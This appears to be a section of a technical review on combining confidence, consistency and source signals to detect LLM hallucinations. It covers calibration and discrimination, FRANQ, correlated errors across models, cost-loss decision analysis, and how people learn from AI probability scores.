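
### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn from graded answers how to turn several signals into a probability. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, first calibrate each score $s_n$ and then fit a logistic regression on the log-odds:

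$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_n b_n \log\frac{s_n}{1-s_n}$$

Adding log-odds can give the true risk where averaging does not. In the earlier example, two independent signals each give an error score of 0.8, and the true risk is 0.94. The regression gives 0.94 if both coefficients are 1 and $b_0$ is 0.

Valentin and colleagues used scores from Mistral 7B on four datasets. They graded them on held-out data with the Brier score:

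| Dataset | Best single score, calibrated | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| BIG-bench (11 mixed tasks) | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| FEVER (claims checked against documents) | 0.063 | 0.054 |

The gain on TriviaQA is large, given that always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.214. Most of the gain probably comes from better discrimination, since the single scores were already calibrated, but the study does not split the Brier score into calibration and discrimination. The FEVER result is less convincing because calibration made the best single score slightly worse. Without calibration, that score had an accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.5% for the combination.

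Other studies disagree about whether training a combination helps. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that the best trained combination had an ECE below 0.06 in every setting, and that logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 graded answers. But Bouchard and Chauhan found that logistic regression did worse than most of the signals it combined. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a logistic regression on the outputs of four detectors had an AUROC 0.031 below that of the best individual detector on TruthfulQA and 0.062 below on RAGTruth. A combination of six signals fitted on mathematics problems also did no better than agreement alone on other datasets (see the section on sorting errors).

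*PARALLAX* attributes its losses to noise amplified by combining weak signals. This can only happen when training data is limited, because a classifier with unlimited data could learn to ignore a useless input. On RAGTruth, even the best detector had an AUROC of only about 0.57, which leaves little for a regression to learn from. Picking the best of several detectors by their test results also overstates how well that detector performs.

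### Letting the source signal choose

A weighted average gives the source signal the same weight for every answer. But the lack of a supporting passage means something different for a claim the model knows well than for one it has guessed. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore use the source signal to decide how much each of the other signals counts. Their method, FRANQ, starts from an identity that holds for any claim $c$:

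$$P(c\text{ true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

AlignScore supplies $P(\text{faithful})$, and $P(\text{unfaithful})$ is one minus that. The signals for the other two parts depend on the length of the answer:

| | If the claim is faithful | If the claim is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Semantic entropy | Sum of eigenvalues |
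| Claims in long answers | Probability of the claim with the passages in the prompt | Probability of the claim without the passages |

The sum of eigenvalues is another consistency signal. It uses the similarity between each pair of sampled answers to estimate how many distinct meanings there are, without assigning each answer to a single cluster.

The claim about the best time to harvest chestnuts had an AlignScore of 0.61. If the signals implied a 95% chance that the claim is true if the passage supports it and a 60% chance if it doesn't, FRANQ would estimate the probability that it is true as 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.60 = 0.81.

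Fadeeva and colleagues made their choice for long answers because they reasoned that an unsupported claim must have come from the model's memory, so the passages only distort the probability. Among unsupported claims, the probability without the passages did detect false ones best, with an AUROC of 0.67. For short answers, they chose semantic entropy when the AlignScore is high and the sum of eigenvalues when it is low, because each did best on those answers.

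FRANQ combines source signals with consistency signals on short answers and with confidence signals on long ones.

### Three ways to calibrate the mixture

The formula requires probabilities, but most signals are on other scales. Fadeeva and colleagues compared three versions of FRANQ. The first puts the raw signals into the formula. The second first calibrates both signals on all the training claims, using isotonic regression. The third calibrates the signal for faithful claims only on faithful claims, and the signal for unfaithful claims only on unfaithful ones.

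The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) for finding wrong short answers, averaged over Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each dataset supplied 200 training questions and 1,000 test questions. The values are comparable only within a column, because the models have different error rates.

| Detector | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
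| Best single signal | 0.629 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.467 |
| Boosted trees, all signals | 0.594 | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.474 |
| Boosted trees, FRANQ's three signals | 0.526 | 0.670 | 0.524 | 0.414 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.553 | 0.641 | 0.523 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ, common calibration | 0.628 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| FRANQ, separate calibration | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.647 | 0.496 |

Without calibration, the mixture did worse than the best single signal on every model. With separate calibration, it did better on every model, but the lead is convincing only for Gemma. For Llama 3B, the lead was only 0.002, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.008. On individual datasets with Llama 3B, FRANQ had a higher AUROC than every single signal on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but a lower AUROC than the best single signal on Natural Questions and PopQA.

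Common calibration accounted for nearly all of the improvement for the two Llama models, but more than half of Falcon's improvement came from calibrating the parts separately.

The boosted trees are classifiers that combine many small decision trees. The version with all signals is the only detector in the table that uses source, confidence and consistency together, and it beat the best single signal on only two models, by small margins. With FRANQ's three signals, the trees scored 0.526 on Llama 3B, while semantic entropy, one of those signals, scored 0.613 alone. Since the trees had semantic entropy as an input, they probably scored lower because they overfitted their small training sets. FRANQ has much less to fit because its formula is fixed and training only sets two calibration curves. On short answers, its performance levelled off after about 120 training examples.

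Fadeeva and colleagues also examined the first tree that the classifier learned for long answers. It splits first on AlignScore, then on the probability with the passages if AlignScore is high or the probability without them if it is low. This is roughly FRANQ's structure, but the classifier was still less accurate than FRANQ.

FRANQ still ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy when half of the passages were rewritten to contain false details, but only after the researchers replaced its signal for faithful answers with the probability the model assigned to the answer without the passages.

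### How calibrating the parts improves the ranking

For Llama 3B's short answers, common calibration lowered FRANQ's ECE from 0.64 to 0.07, as expected. It also raised the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.797, and separate calibration raised it to 0.802. As explained earlier, recalibration cannot improve a detector's ordering, so the rise in AUROC needs an explanation.

The rule applies to recalibrating one final score, but FRANQ calibrates its component signals before combining them. This can change how an answer scored mostly by one signal ranks against an answer scored mostly by the other.

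Suppose a source check sorts 400 answers cleanly into supported and unsupported, so that the mixture takes each answer's score from just one signal. The two signals are on different scales:

| Answers (100 each) | Raw error score | Wrong answers | Score after separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, samples agree | 0.6 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Supported, samples vary | 0.8 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Unsupported, samples agree | 0.1 | 40 | 0.40 |
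| Unsupported, samples vary | 0.3 | 80 | 0.80 |

Each signal ranks its own answers correctly. But when their raw scores are combined, all the unsupported answers rank as safer than all the supported ones, and the AUROC is 0.36. Calibrating each signal before combining them puts the four groups in the right order and raises the AUROC to 0.81.

Recalibrating the raw mixture afterwards with an isotonic fit would not help, because the fit cannot reverse the order of the groups and so gives every answer the base rate, 0.39. Miscalibration in the parts has therefore caused poor discrimination in the mixture. In CORP's version of the split, discrimination is zero for the raw mixture and 0.073 for the calibrated one.

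Murphy's original discrimination term is 0.073 in both cases because, as Prati and Johari note, it ignores the direction of the ordering. It would fall only if the mixing gave different groups the same score. If the first group's raw score were 0.3 instead of 0.6, that group would merge with the last one. The merged group would have an error rate of 42.5%, Murphy's term would drop to 0.003, and no relabelling could separate the two groups. These collisions are common with a continuous source signal such as AlignScore.

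Calibration can at best recover information that the signals jointly contain, so it adds nothing new about an individual answer here. The source signal already showed which group each answer belonged to, but combining the signals on the wrong scales lost that information.

Separate calibration matches the formula more closely, since $P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{faithful})$ is a rate among faithful claims, but the result is still an approximation. FRANQ estimates faithfulness from AlignScore alone and leaves out other signals that bear on it. In the long-answer data, for example, a low probability without the passages predicted faithfulness fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 once the direction is reversed.

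More calibration can also make a detector worse. When Fadeeva and colleagues calibrated AlignScore against faithfulness labels as well, the AUROC on long answers fell from 0.641 to 0.587. AlignScore was already well calibrated for faithfulness, so the extra fit had little to correct and may have blurred useful differences between scores. Replacing AlignScore with a yes-or-no verdict at 0.5 also hurt the calibrated versions. On short answers, the PR-AUC of the separately calibrated version fell from 0.631 to 0.556.

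### Long answers

The results for claims in long answers are much less regular. The table again gives PR-AUC for finding false claims. A random ordering would score roughly 0.06.

| Detector | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Boosted trees, all signals | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
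| FRANQ, common calibration | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.150 |
| FRANQ, separate calibration | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

Separate calibration did better than the best single signal on two models and worse on the other two. Common calibration gave the best result for Gemma but roughly halved the score for Falcon. The paper reports AUROC for Llama 3B, where calibration made almost no difference: 0.646 without it, 0.653 with common calibration and 0.641 with separate calibration.

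False claims were too rare for firm conclusions. At the published error rates, the test sets for Llama 8B and Gemma contain fewer than 30 false claims each. The 300 training claims for Llama 8B would contain about 15, which are split between two curves in separate calibration. The short-answer results are therefore better evidence of the effect of calibrating the parts.

Calibration improved on long answers, with Llama 3B's ECE falling from 0.44 to 0.02 or 0.03, but giving every claim an error score of 0.06 would achieve an ECE at least as low.

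### A composite that did not predict errors

Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, combined signals with weights they set by hand. Their system uses language models to find out why a Wi-Fi connection failed, working from a recording of the network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyses each recording in three separate runs, Llama 3.3 70B gives a second opinion, and Claude Opus 4.1 compares the candidate diagnoses with the recording and writes the final one. The reliability score is

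$$C = 0.75\,(0.4E + 0.3S_{\text{frames}} + 0.3S_{\text{verdict}}) + 0.25A$$

The source signal $E$ is the share of cited frames (single transmissions) that exist in the recording, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model itself marks as supporting its verdict. $S_{\text{frames}}$ measures how much the runs agree on the decisive frames, and $S_{\text{verdict}}$ is the share of runs that reach the most common verdict. $A$ measures how much the two models agree on the decisive frames and the verdict.

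| Score | Diagnosis it should predict | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | One run of Sonnet | 16.3% | 0.57 |
| Composite | Majority vote of the runs | 25.0% | 0.55 |
| Composite | Final diagnosis by Opus | 4.0% | 0.41 |

The study covers about 100 cases. The 0.41 in the last row is based on only four errors, so its standard error is about 0.15 and it is compatible with guessing. Henry and colleagues treat the result as good news, because the final step corrects so many errors that few are left to predict. That may explain the last row, but it does not explain the 0.55, where about 26 diagnoses were wrong.

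The majority vote is a better explanation. Every recording in the study contained a real failure, but the runs often agreed that there was no problem or too little evidence. The vote missed half of the failures, while a single run missed 21%. Agreement counted in favour of these wrong verdicts, as it does for any error repeated consistently across runs.

The source signal could not make up for this because it checks whether the evidence exists but not whether the diagnosis follows from it. In one case, Sonnet cited real frames in which a secure address lookup got no reply and concluded that the lookup had failed, although an ordinary lookup had succeeded straight afterwards. $E$ was also below its threshold in all 92 cases with a composite under 0.5. Henry and colleagues blame the prompt, which did not reliably get the model to mark supporting evidence when its verdict was not a failure.

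The composite was badly calibrated too. It averaged 0.29, while 96% of the final diagnoses were right, so its ECE as a probability of being correct is at least 0.67. The system is meant to accept a diagnosis automatically at 0.70 or above, but the highest composite in the study was 0.625, so every case would have gone to a person. Recalibration could fix the scale, but it could not make the score able to pick out errors.

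### What a second model adds

A judge or second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much the overlap costs. Let two models accept false claims at the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

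$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Disagreement between the models then exposes this share of the better model's errors:

$$\text{coverage} = 1-\frac{FA}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both accept the same 2.5%, and disagreement exposes only about half of the better model's errors.

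The same formula applies to any two alarms. In the either/or example above, two checks that each miss 30% of wrong answers would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, and 17% if their misses had a correlation of 0.4.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's judgement from its answer or from a probe of its activations. When they used probes, disagreement between two models exposed on average only about two fifths of the better model's errors.

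Choosing a second model from another family, as is commonly advised, made errors less alike but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, while the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong.

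Accuracy made more of a difference. With both set to accept the same number of claims, probes shared errors on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers. This was almost entirely because the probes made fewer errors; the errors they did make were at least as correlated. The result fits the earlier finding by Tan and colleagues that a larger second model brought most of the gain on self-consistent errors.

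Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on both models' activations to find false claims among those that both accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data and about 0.65 on new datasets. A classifier using only one model's activations did just as well.

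In these experiments, both models judged claims that someone else had supplied. The researchers note that the errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's answers.

Two other studies found little benefit from simply adding models. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), none of three groups of language models outperformed the best single model on any measure. In the Wi-Fi study, adding Llama to the majority vote raised a score for finding the right frames only from 0.842 to 0.845. The full system reached 0.957, but a simpler version with one run of Sonnet, no Llama and the same final check by Opus reached 0.964. Henry and colleagues argue that the second opinion helps on difficult cases, but their comparisons don't test this, because none removes only Llama from the full system.

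### Comparisons that isolate a signal

To measure what a signal contributes to a combined detector, a study has to run the detector with and without that signal on the same answers. Most studies instead compare the full detector with each signal alone, which shows whether combining signals helps but not which signals are responsible for the improvement.

| Study | Signals combined | Main comparison | Isolates a signal? |
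|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Confidence, consistency, judges | Tuned average against each scorer | No |
| Valentin and colleagues | Varies by dataset | Repeated sampling with and without P(True) | Yes, for one pair |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Source with confidence or consistency | Mixture against each signal; one part swapped for another | Partly |
| Henry and colleagues | Source, consistency, second model | Composite against correctness | No |

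On TriviaQA, Valentin and colleagues added P(True), a confidence signal, to SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against repeated samples. Together they matched SelfCheckGPT's nine-call performance with three model calls, so a confidence signal can replace much of the sampling. Valentin and colleagues also searched all subsets of their scores for the best one at each level of compute. But they used consistency signals only on TriviaQA, where the model answered without documents, so no subset combined source and consistency signals.

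FRANQ's performance on long answers depended heavily on which signal it used for unfaithful claims, and hardly at all on which it used for faithful ones. On short answers, many pairs of signals did about equally well. These tests swapped one signal for another in the same role and always kept AlignScore, so they don't measure how much AlignScore contributes.

Apart from the signals it uses, a trained detector can also gain from reading tokens in sequence. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with entailment, token probabilities and word overlap with the source. It reports an AUROC of 0.84, and reading in sequence accounts for its 11-point gain over classifiers that score each token separately.

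*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) comes closest to a full comparison. Its method combines the model's self-assessment, support from the source and the variation among ten new samples. Across nine combinations of model and task, the paper compares this method with single signals, the mean and maximum of all three, and a logistic regression trained on labels, using measures that include AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. No baseline combines just two signals, so the comparison cannot show what each signal adds to the other two. The paper also does not split the Brier score into calibration and discrimination components.

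### The missing test

No published study seems to have taken one set of answers, tried every subset of the three kinds of signal and split each Brier score into calibration and discrimination. Three signals form seven subsets: each alone, three pairs, and all three together. If $D(S)$ is the discrimination term of the best detector built from the subset $S$, the contribution of another signal $j$ is

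$$\Delta_j(S) = D(S\cup\{j\}) - D(S)$$

A signal's contribution depends on which signals are already in the subset, so testing single signals and the full set is not enough. Suppose confidence and consistency each have a discrimination of 0.050 alone and 0.055 together. Each looks valuable when tested alone but nearly worthless when removed from the pair, because removing it lowers discrimination by only 0.005. The two signals mostly duplicate each other, so a developer needs one of them but not both.

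The method of combining signals has to be the same for all subsets, and it must let the source signal change how the others are interpreted. FRANQ's results suggest that a source check may help with this interpretation even if it can't tell true claims from false ones by itself. A plain weighted average would miss that contribution. A logistic regression could include it through terms that multiply the source signal by each of the others.

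Each detector would need to be calibrated on one set of answers and tested on another, so that a badly scaled signal is not mistaken for an uninformative one. CORP is better than Murphy's formula for separating calibration from discrimination because it penalises a composite that ranks groups in the wrong order. The labels must record whether each answer is true, because if they recorded faithfulness to the source, the source signal would score best almost by definition.

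Fadeeva and colleagues' short-answer experiments already contain most of what such a test requires. They used 4,000 test questions per model, graded the answers for truth, and computed all three kinds of signal for them. Their version with rewritten passages is equally important, because ordinary Wikipedia passages are mostly correct and lead to few correctly sourced errors. A signal that catches those errors could therefore look almost useless on the original passages.

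## What calibration and discrimination are worth when someone must act

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to estimate what forecasts are worth. Someone who faces possible bad weather can protect against it at a cost $C$, which they pay whether or not it comes. Without protection, they lose $L$ if it comes and nothing otherwise. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century.

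For a hallucination detector, $C$ is the effort of checking an answer and $L$ is the harm from an uncaught error. We assume for now that a check always finds the error. An unchecked answer with probability $q$ of being wrong causes an average harm of $qL$, so checking it is worthwhile when $qL$ exceeds $C$, or equivalently when $q$ exceeds $C/L$.

Richardson compares a forecast with two benchmarks. A user who knows only the base rate either always checks or never checks, whichever is cheaper, while a user with perfect knowledge checks only the wrong answers. If these cost $E_{\text{base}}$ and $E_{\text{perfect}}$, and following the detector costs $E$, the detector's value is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

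$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The table gives total costs for the thousand-answer example, in which 200 answers are wrong, with $L = 1$.

| Cost of a check | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | Base rate only | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 80 | 65 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 130 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 190 | 190 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 230 | 200 | 200 | 160 |

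When a check costs 0.3, the raw scores of 0.5 and 0.9 are both above the threshold, so the user pays 150 for 500 checks and loses 25 to missed errors. Recalibration lowers the 0.5 to 0.15, so the user pays 60 for only 200 checks and loses 70 to missed errors. The detector's value rises from 18% to 50% because the 45 extra missed errors cost less than the 300 checks that would have found them.

At 0.6, both versions send the same 200 answers for checking, so recalibration makes no difference. At 0.8, trusting the raw scores gives worse results than ignoring the detector.

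### The Brier score as an average over costs

The Brier score follows from this model if we average over every possible cost of a check. Keep $L = 1$ and count only the cost beyond that of perfect knowledge. A right answer with the score $s$ wastes a check whenever $C$ is below $s$. A wrong answer slips through whenever $C$ is above $s$, which costs 1 instead of the $C$ that a check would have cost. Averaged over all values of $C$ from 0 to 1, the excess is

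$$\int_0^s C\,dC = \frac{s^2}{2} \quad\text{(right answer)}, \qquad \int_s^1 (1-C)\,dC = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2} \quad\text{(wrong answer)}$$

These are half the squared gaps in the Brier score, so the average excess cost per answer is $BS/2$. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) get the full Brier score because they scale the costs of the two kinds of mistake to add up to 2. They credit Murphy with a similar result. Counting excess cost instead of total cost doesn't affect comparisons between detectors, because the two differ by an amount that depends only on the outcomes (*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, 2021).

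The terms of Murphy's split can therefore also be read as costs. In the example, the miscalibration term is 0.0505, so recalibration saves 25 per thousand answers, averaged over the range of check costs. The saving is 45 when a check costs 0.3, nearly 105 when it costs just under 0.5, and zero over about a third of the range. It varies because recalibration saves money only where it changes a decision, just as confidence weighting could help in Althoubi's experiments only where it changed a vote.

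The Brier skill score equals the total saving across all cost ratios divided by the total possible saving, so it gives more weight to users who have more to save. Palmer and Richardson (2014) state in *Decisions, decisions…!* that it equals the average of $V$ over all cost ratios, which is slightly too simple. For the recalibrated detector, the skill score is 33%, while the plain average of $V$ is 21%.

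An average over all cost ratios also gives equal weight to ratios that real users may not have. Richardson lists ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are low because protection usually costs little compared with the loss. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, yet users with a suitable low cost ratio could get about 60% of the possible saving. Value is highest when the cost ratio equals the base rate. At that point, it equals the share of events caught minus the share of non-events that trigger false alarms. A detector of rare errors can therefore have a poor Brier score and be very useful to someone whose checks cost little compared with the loss from an error.

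*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging only over a realistic range of thresholds. For the Brier score, this means moving every detector score below the range up to its lower end and every one above it down to its upper end, computing the Brier score, and then subtracting the Brier score that the true outcomes would get if they were moved the same way. If a check costs between 0.05 and 0.2 in the example, recalibration saves an average of 7 per thousand answers instead of 25. The saving is smaller because most of the miscalibration is in the scores of 0.5 and 0.9, and users with check costs this low would nearly always check those answers anyway.

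### Setting the threshold from costs or from labelled cases

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss from miscalibration at a single threshold. If a score and the error rate $c$ among answers with that score lie on opposite sides of $C/L$, miscalibration causes a loss of $L\,|c - C/L|$ per answer. If they lie on the same side, miscalibration causes no loss, however large it is. In the example with $C = 0.3$, the score and error rate are on opposite sides only for the 300 answers with a score of 0.5, and the loss is 300 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 45.

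The developer can recover it by recalibrating the scores and keeping the threshold at 0.3, or by keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold to, say, 0.7. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating if the error rate never falls as the score rises. Moving the threshold doesn't save any labelling, because finding the right one takes the same knowledge of error rates. A tuned threshold also suits only one cost ratio, whereas recalibrated scores work for users with different costs.

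In their experiments with six pretrained models and 14 hate-speech datasets, the estimated loss from miscalibration at the chosen threshold explained 88% of the variance in the gain from recalibration. ECE and three other measures of calibration error explained very little of it. Isotonic regression gained more than the newer recalibration methods and ran at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning and retraining on the inputs gained even more, because they could separate cases with the same original score.

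How someone sets the threshold can affect which of two detectors is better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes classifier, which ranks cases well (AUROC 0.79) but gives poor probabilities, with a decision tree, which ranks them less well (0.67) but gives better probabilities. The table shows their expected losses, averaged over all cost ratios.

| How the threshold is set | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
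|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Best threshold for each cost ratio | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The tree has the lower loss when users take the scores at face value, but naive Bayes does better when they use only the ranking. The losses in the last row equal the Brier score after isotonic recalibration, which is uncertainty minus CORP's discrimination term. So if a developer tunes the threshold on labelled cases like those in use, discrimination limits how low the loss can go. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these losses optimistic, since the best threshold on one set of cases may not be the best on another.

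A threshold tuned on old cases can fail badly when the base rate changes. In the earlier variant with ten times as many right answers, the tuned policy of checking everything with a score of 0.9 requires 830 checks at 0.3 each and misses 70 errors, for a total of 319, against 200 for never checking. Someone with calibrated probabilities who learns of the change can divide the odds of an error by ten, which lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.16, and stop checking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine costs and base rates into one quantity, called skew, because changing either has the same effect on the best threshold. Here, the change is equivalent to raising the threshold on the old probabilities from 0.3 to 0.81.

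Even among perfectly calibrated detectors, the one with the larger discrimination term isn't always the better choice. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) construct two such detectors that both have a discrimination term of 1/12 on cases that are positive half the time. The first gives a probability of 0 to a sixth of the cases, 0.5 to two thirds and 1 to the remaining sixth. The second gives 0.21 to half the cases and 0.79 to the other half. If the cases are a thousand answers and a check costs 0.25, using the first detector costs 208 and using the second costs 231. If a check costs 0.5, the first costs 417 and the second 356. The first detector is better at finding answers that are safe to skip when the check cost is low, but its many scores of 0.5 don't help someone whose threshold is also 0.5.

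The value of an extra signal also depends on the threshold. Suppose the 300 answers with a score of 0.5 are split by whether their documents support them, as in the earlier example. When a check costs 0.12, the split saves 19 because the user can skip the supported answers. When a check costs 0.3, the split saves 10 because the user can check the unsupported ones. When a check costs 0.6, the split saves nothing.

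### When a check can spoil a right answer

The cost-loss model treats a false alarm as a wasted check. If a language model rewrites every flagged answer, a false alarm can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula for the error rate that remains after such a correction step:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,\varphi\rho$$

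Here $e_0$ is the original error rate, $r_d$ is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and $r_p$ is the share of those that the rewrite corrects. Among right answers, $\varphi$ is the share that the detector flags, and $\rho$ is the share of those that the rewrite makes wrong. The errors that remain are the wrong answers that the system fails to flag or correct, plus the right answers that it flags and makes wrong.

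The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on 528 questions about chemicals and materials. A program extracted each formula or measured value from the answer and looked it up in reference databases. When the answer disagreed with the reference value, the program gave the model that value and asked again. Among answers that stated a molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. The program caught 82% of the errors and the model repaired 97% of those, which predicts an error rate of 4.5% if false alarms do no harm. The failure rate after correction was 25% if answers without a formula that the program could read also count as failures.

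Nearly all the improvement came from the two open models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, but GPT-5.5's started at 1%. A model that accurate has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones that a rewrite could break. If the detection and repair rates stay the same, but the detector also flags 10% of right answers and the rewrite breaks 10% of those, an error rate of 1% would rise to 1.2%.

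This happened on a set of 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both had every constant right before correction, but afterwards Claude Sonnet 5 had 97% right and GPT-5.5 had 94%. All the harm came from false alarms caused by an outdated reference value for one constant, and correcting that value removed the harm to both models. If its source contains a mistake, a source check can therefore spoil right answers as well as pass wrong ones.

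Polat and colleagues added a consistency signal for formation energies, the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms. The database check caught only 19% of formation-energy errors. Adding the signal raised this to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the signal flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the right ones, so at that threshold it didn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, was 28%, which must be about the overall error rate. The signal also didn't supply the correct value, so the model mostly had to guess again.

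False alarms can easily cancel the gain. Let $F$ be the share of answers flagged and $\pi$ the precision. Repairs lower the error rate by $\pi F r_p$, and breakages raise it by $(1-\pi)F\rho$. At a precision of 28%, a model that repairs one in five of the wrong answers it rewrites loses the whole benefit if it also breaks about one in thirteen of the right ones.

The formula also implies a threshold for rewriting. If an answer has a risk $q$ of being wrong, a rewrite helps on average only when $q r_p$ exceeds $(1-q)\rho$, that is, when

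$$q > \frac{\rho}{r_p + \rho}$$

With a breakage rate of 8%, the threshold is about 0.08 if the system has the correct value and repairs 97% of errors, and 0.29 if it repairs only 20%. A system needs calibrated risks to apply such a rule. Polat and colleagues calibrated a trust score, the share of an answer's claims that passed the check, and its ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.060 on held-out answers. But when they used the score to block doubtful rewrites of the physical constants, it blocked none. Each answer made just one claim, so the score added no information to the detector's yes or no.

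Correction can also fail to help when it targets the wrong part of an answer. On 52 tasks that used a chemical fact to derive a further result, such as a molar mass, accuracy was 83% without correction and 80% when the facts were corrected. Of 205 flags audited, 203 concerned claims with no bearing on the final answer. When the researchers also checked the derived result, accuracy rose to 90%.

### People who learn from a model's probabilities

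Often a person decides what to do with a detector's score, and the scores they see can change how sure they are of their own judgments. Hegeman and colleagues studied this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the truth after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI model's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells without the AI or any feedback. The researchers analyzed only the 120 first judgments of new images from this last stage.

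Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was 94% accurate, but each of three groups saw them in a different form. One group saw the original probabilities, which were underconfident and had a miscalibration term of 0.036. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, with a term of 0.005. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The group's miscalibration term fell by 0.020, from 0.063 to 0.041 after rounding, while the other groups' terms hardly changed. Each term comes from about 100 judgments per person in five bins, so sampling noise makes it too high by about 0.01. This noise affects all three groups alike, so it can't explain the difference between them.

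The group's discrimination term rose by 0.010, from 0.058, but this gain was not clearly larger than the other groups' gains. All three groups also improved by about three percentage points at telling blasts from other cells.

The recalibrated probabilities probably failed to help because they showed the wrong level of certainty for a beginner. Participants were right about 70% of the time at first, yet almost half of their judgments were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The recalibrated model was justifiably that certain about more than 80% of the images, which gave overconfident novices no reason to be more cautious. The cautious version gave them a reason, and in the group that saw it, a stated 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 65% before they saw it and 77% after, leaving other biases aside.

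Participants seem to have copied the model's general caution without learning which cells warranted it. To test this, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated everyone's judgments, which cancels any uniform shift in confidence. A slight improvement remained, about the same size in all three groups. This comparison was exploratory and relied on inspecting graphs, but it agrees with the discrimination terms.

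Ignoring small effects of binning, the group's Brier score improved from about 0.255 to 0.223. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the participants' initial probabilities, taken at face value, were worse than a constant 50%, even though their judgments did separate the cells. Two thirds of the improvement came from calibration. A hospital that collected these judgments could have achieved that part by recalibrating them, without training the participants, but someone acting on their own judgment has to get the probabilities right unaided.

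The participants never saw the AI's advice while making a decision, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector should display cautious scores. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser expressed more certainty. They recommend keeping a model's calibrated probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching.
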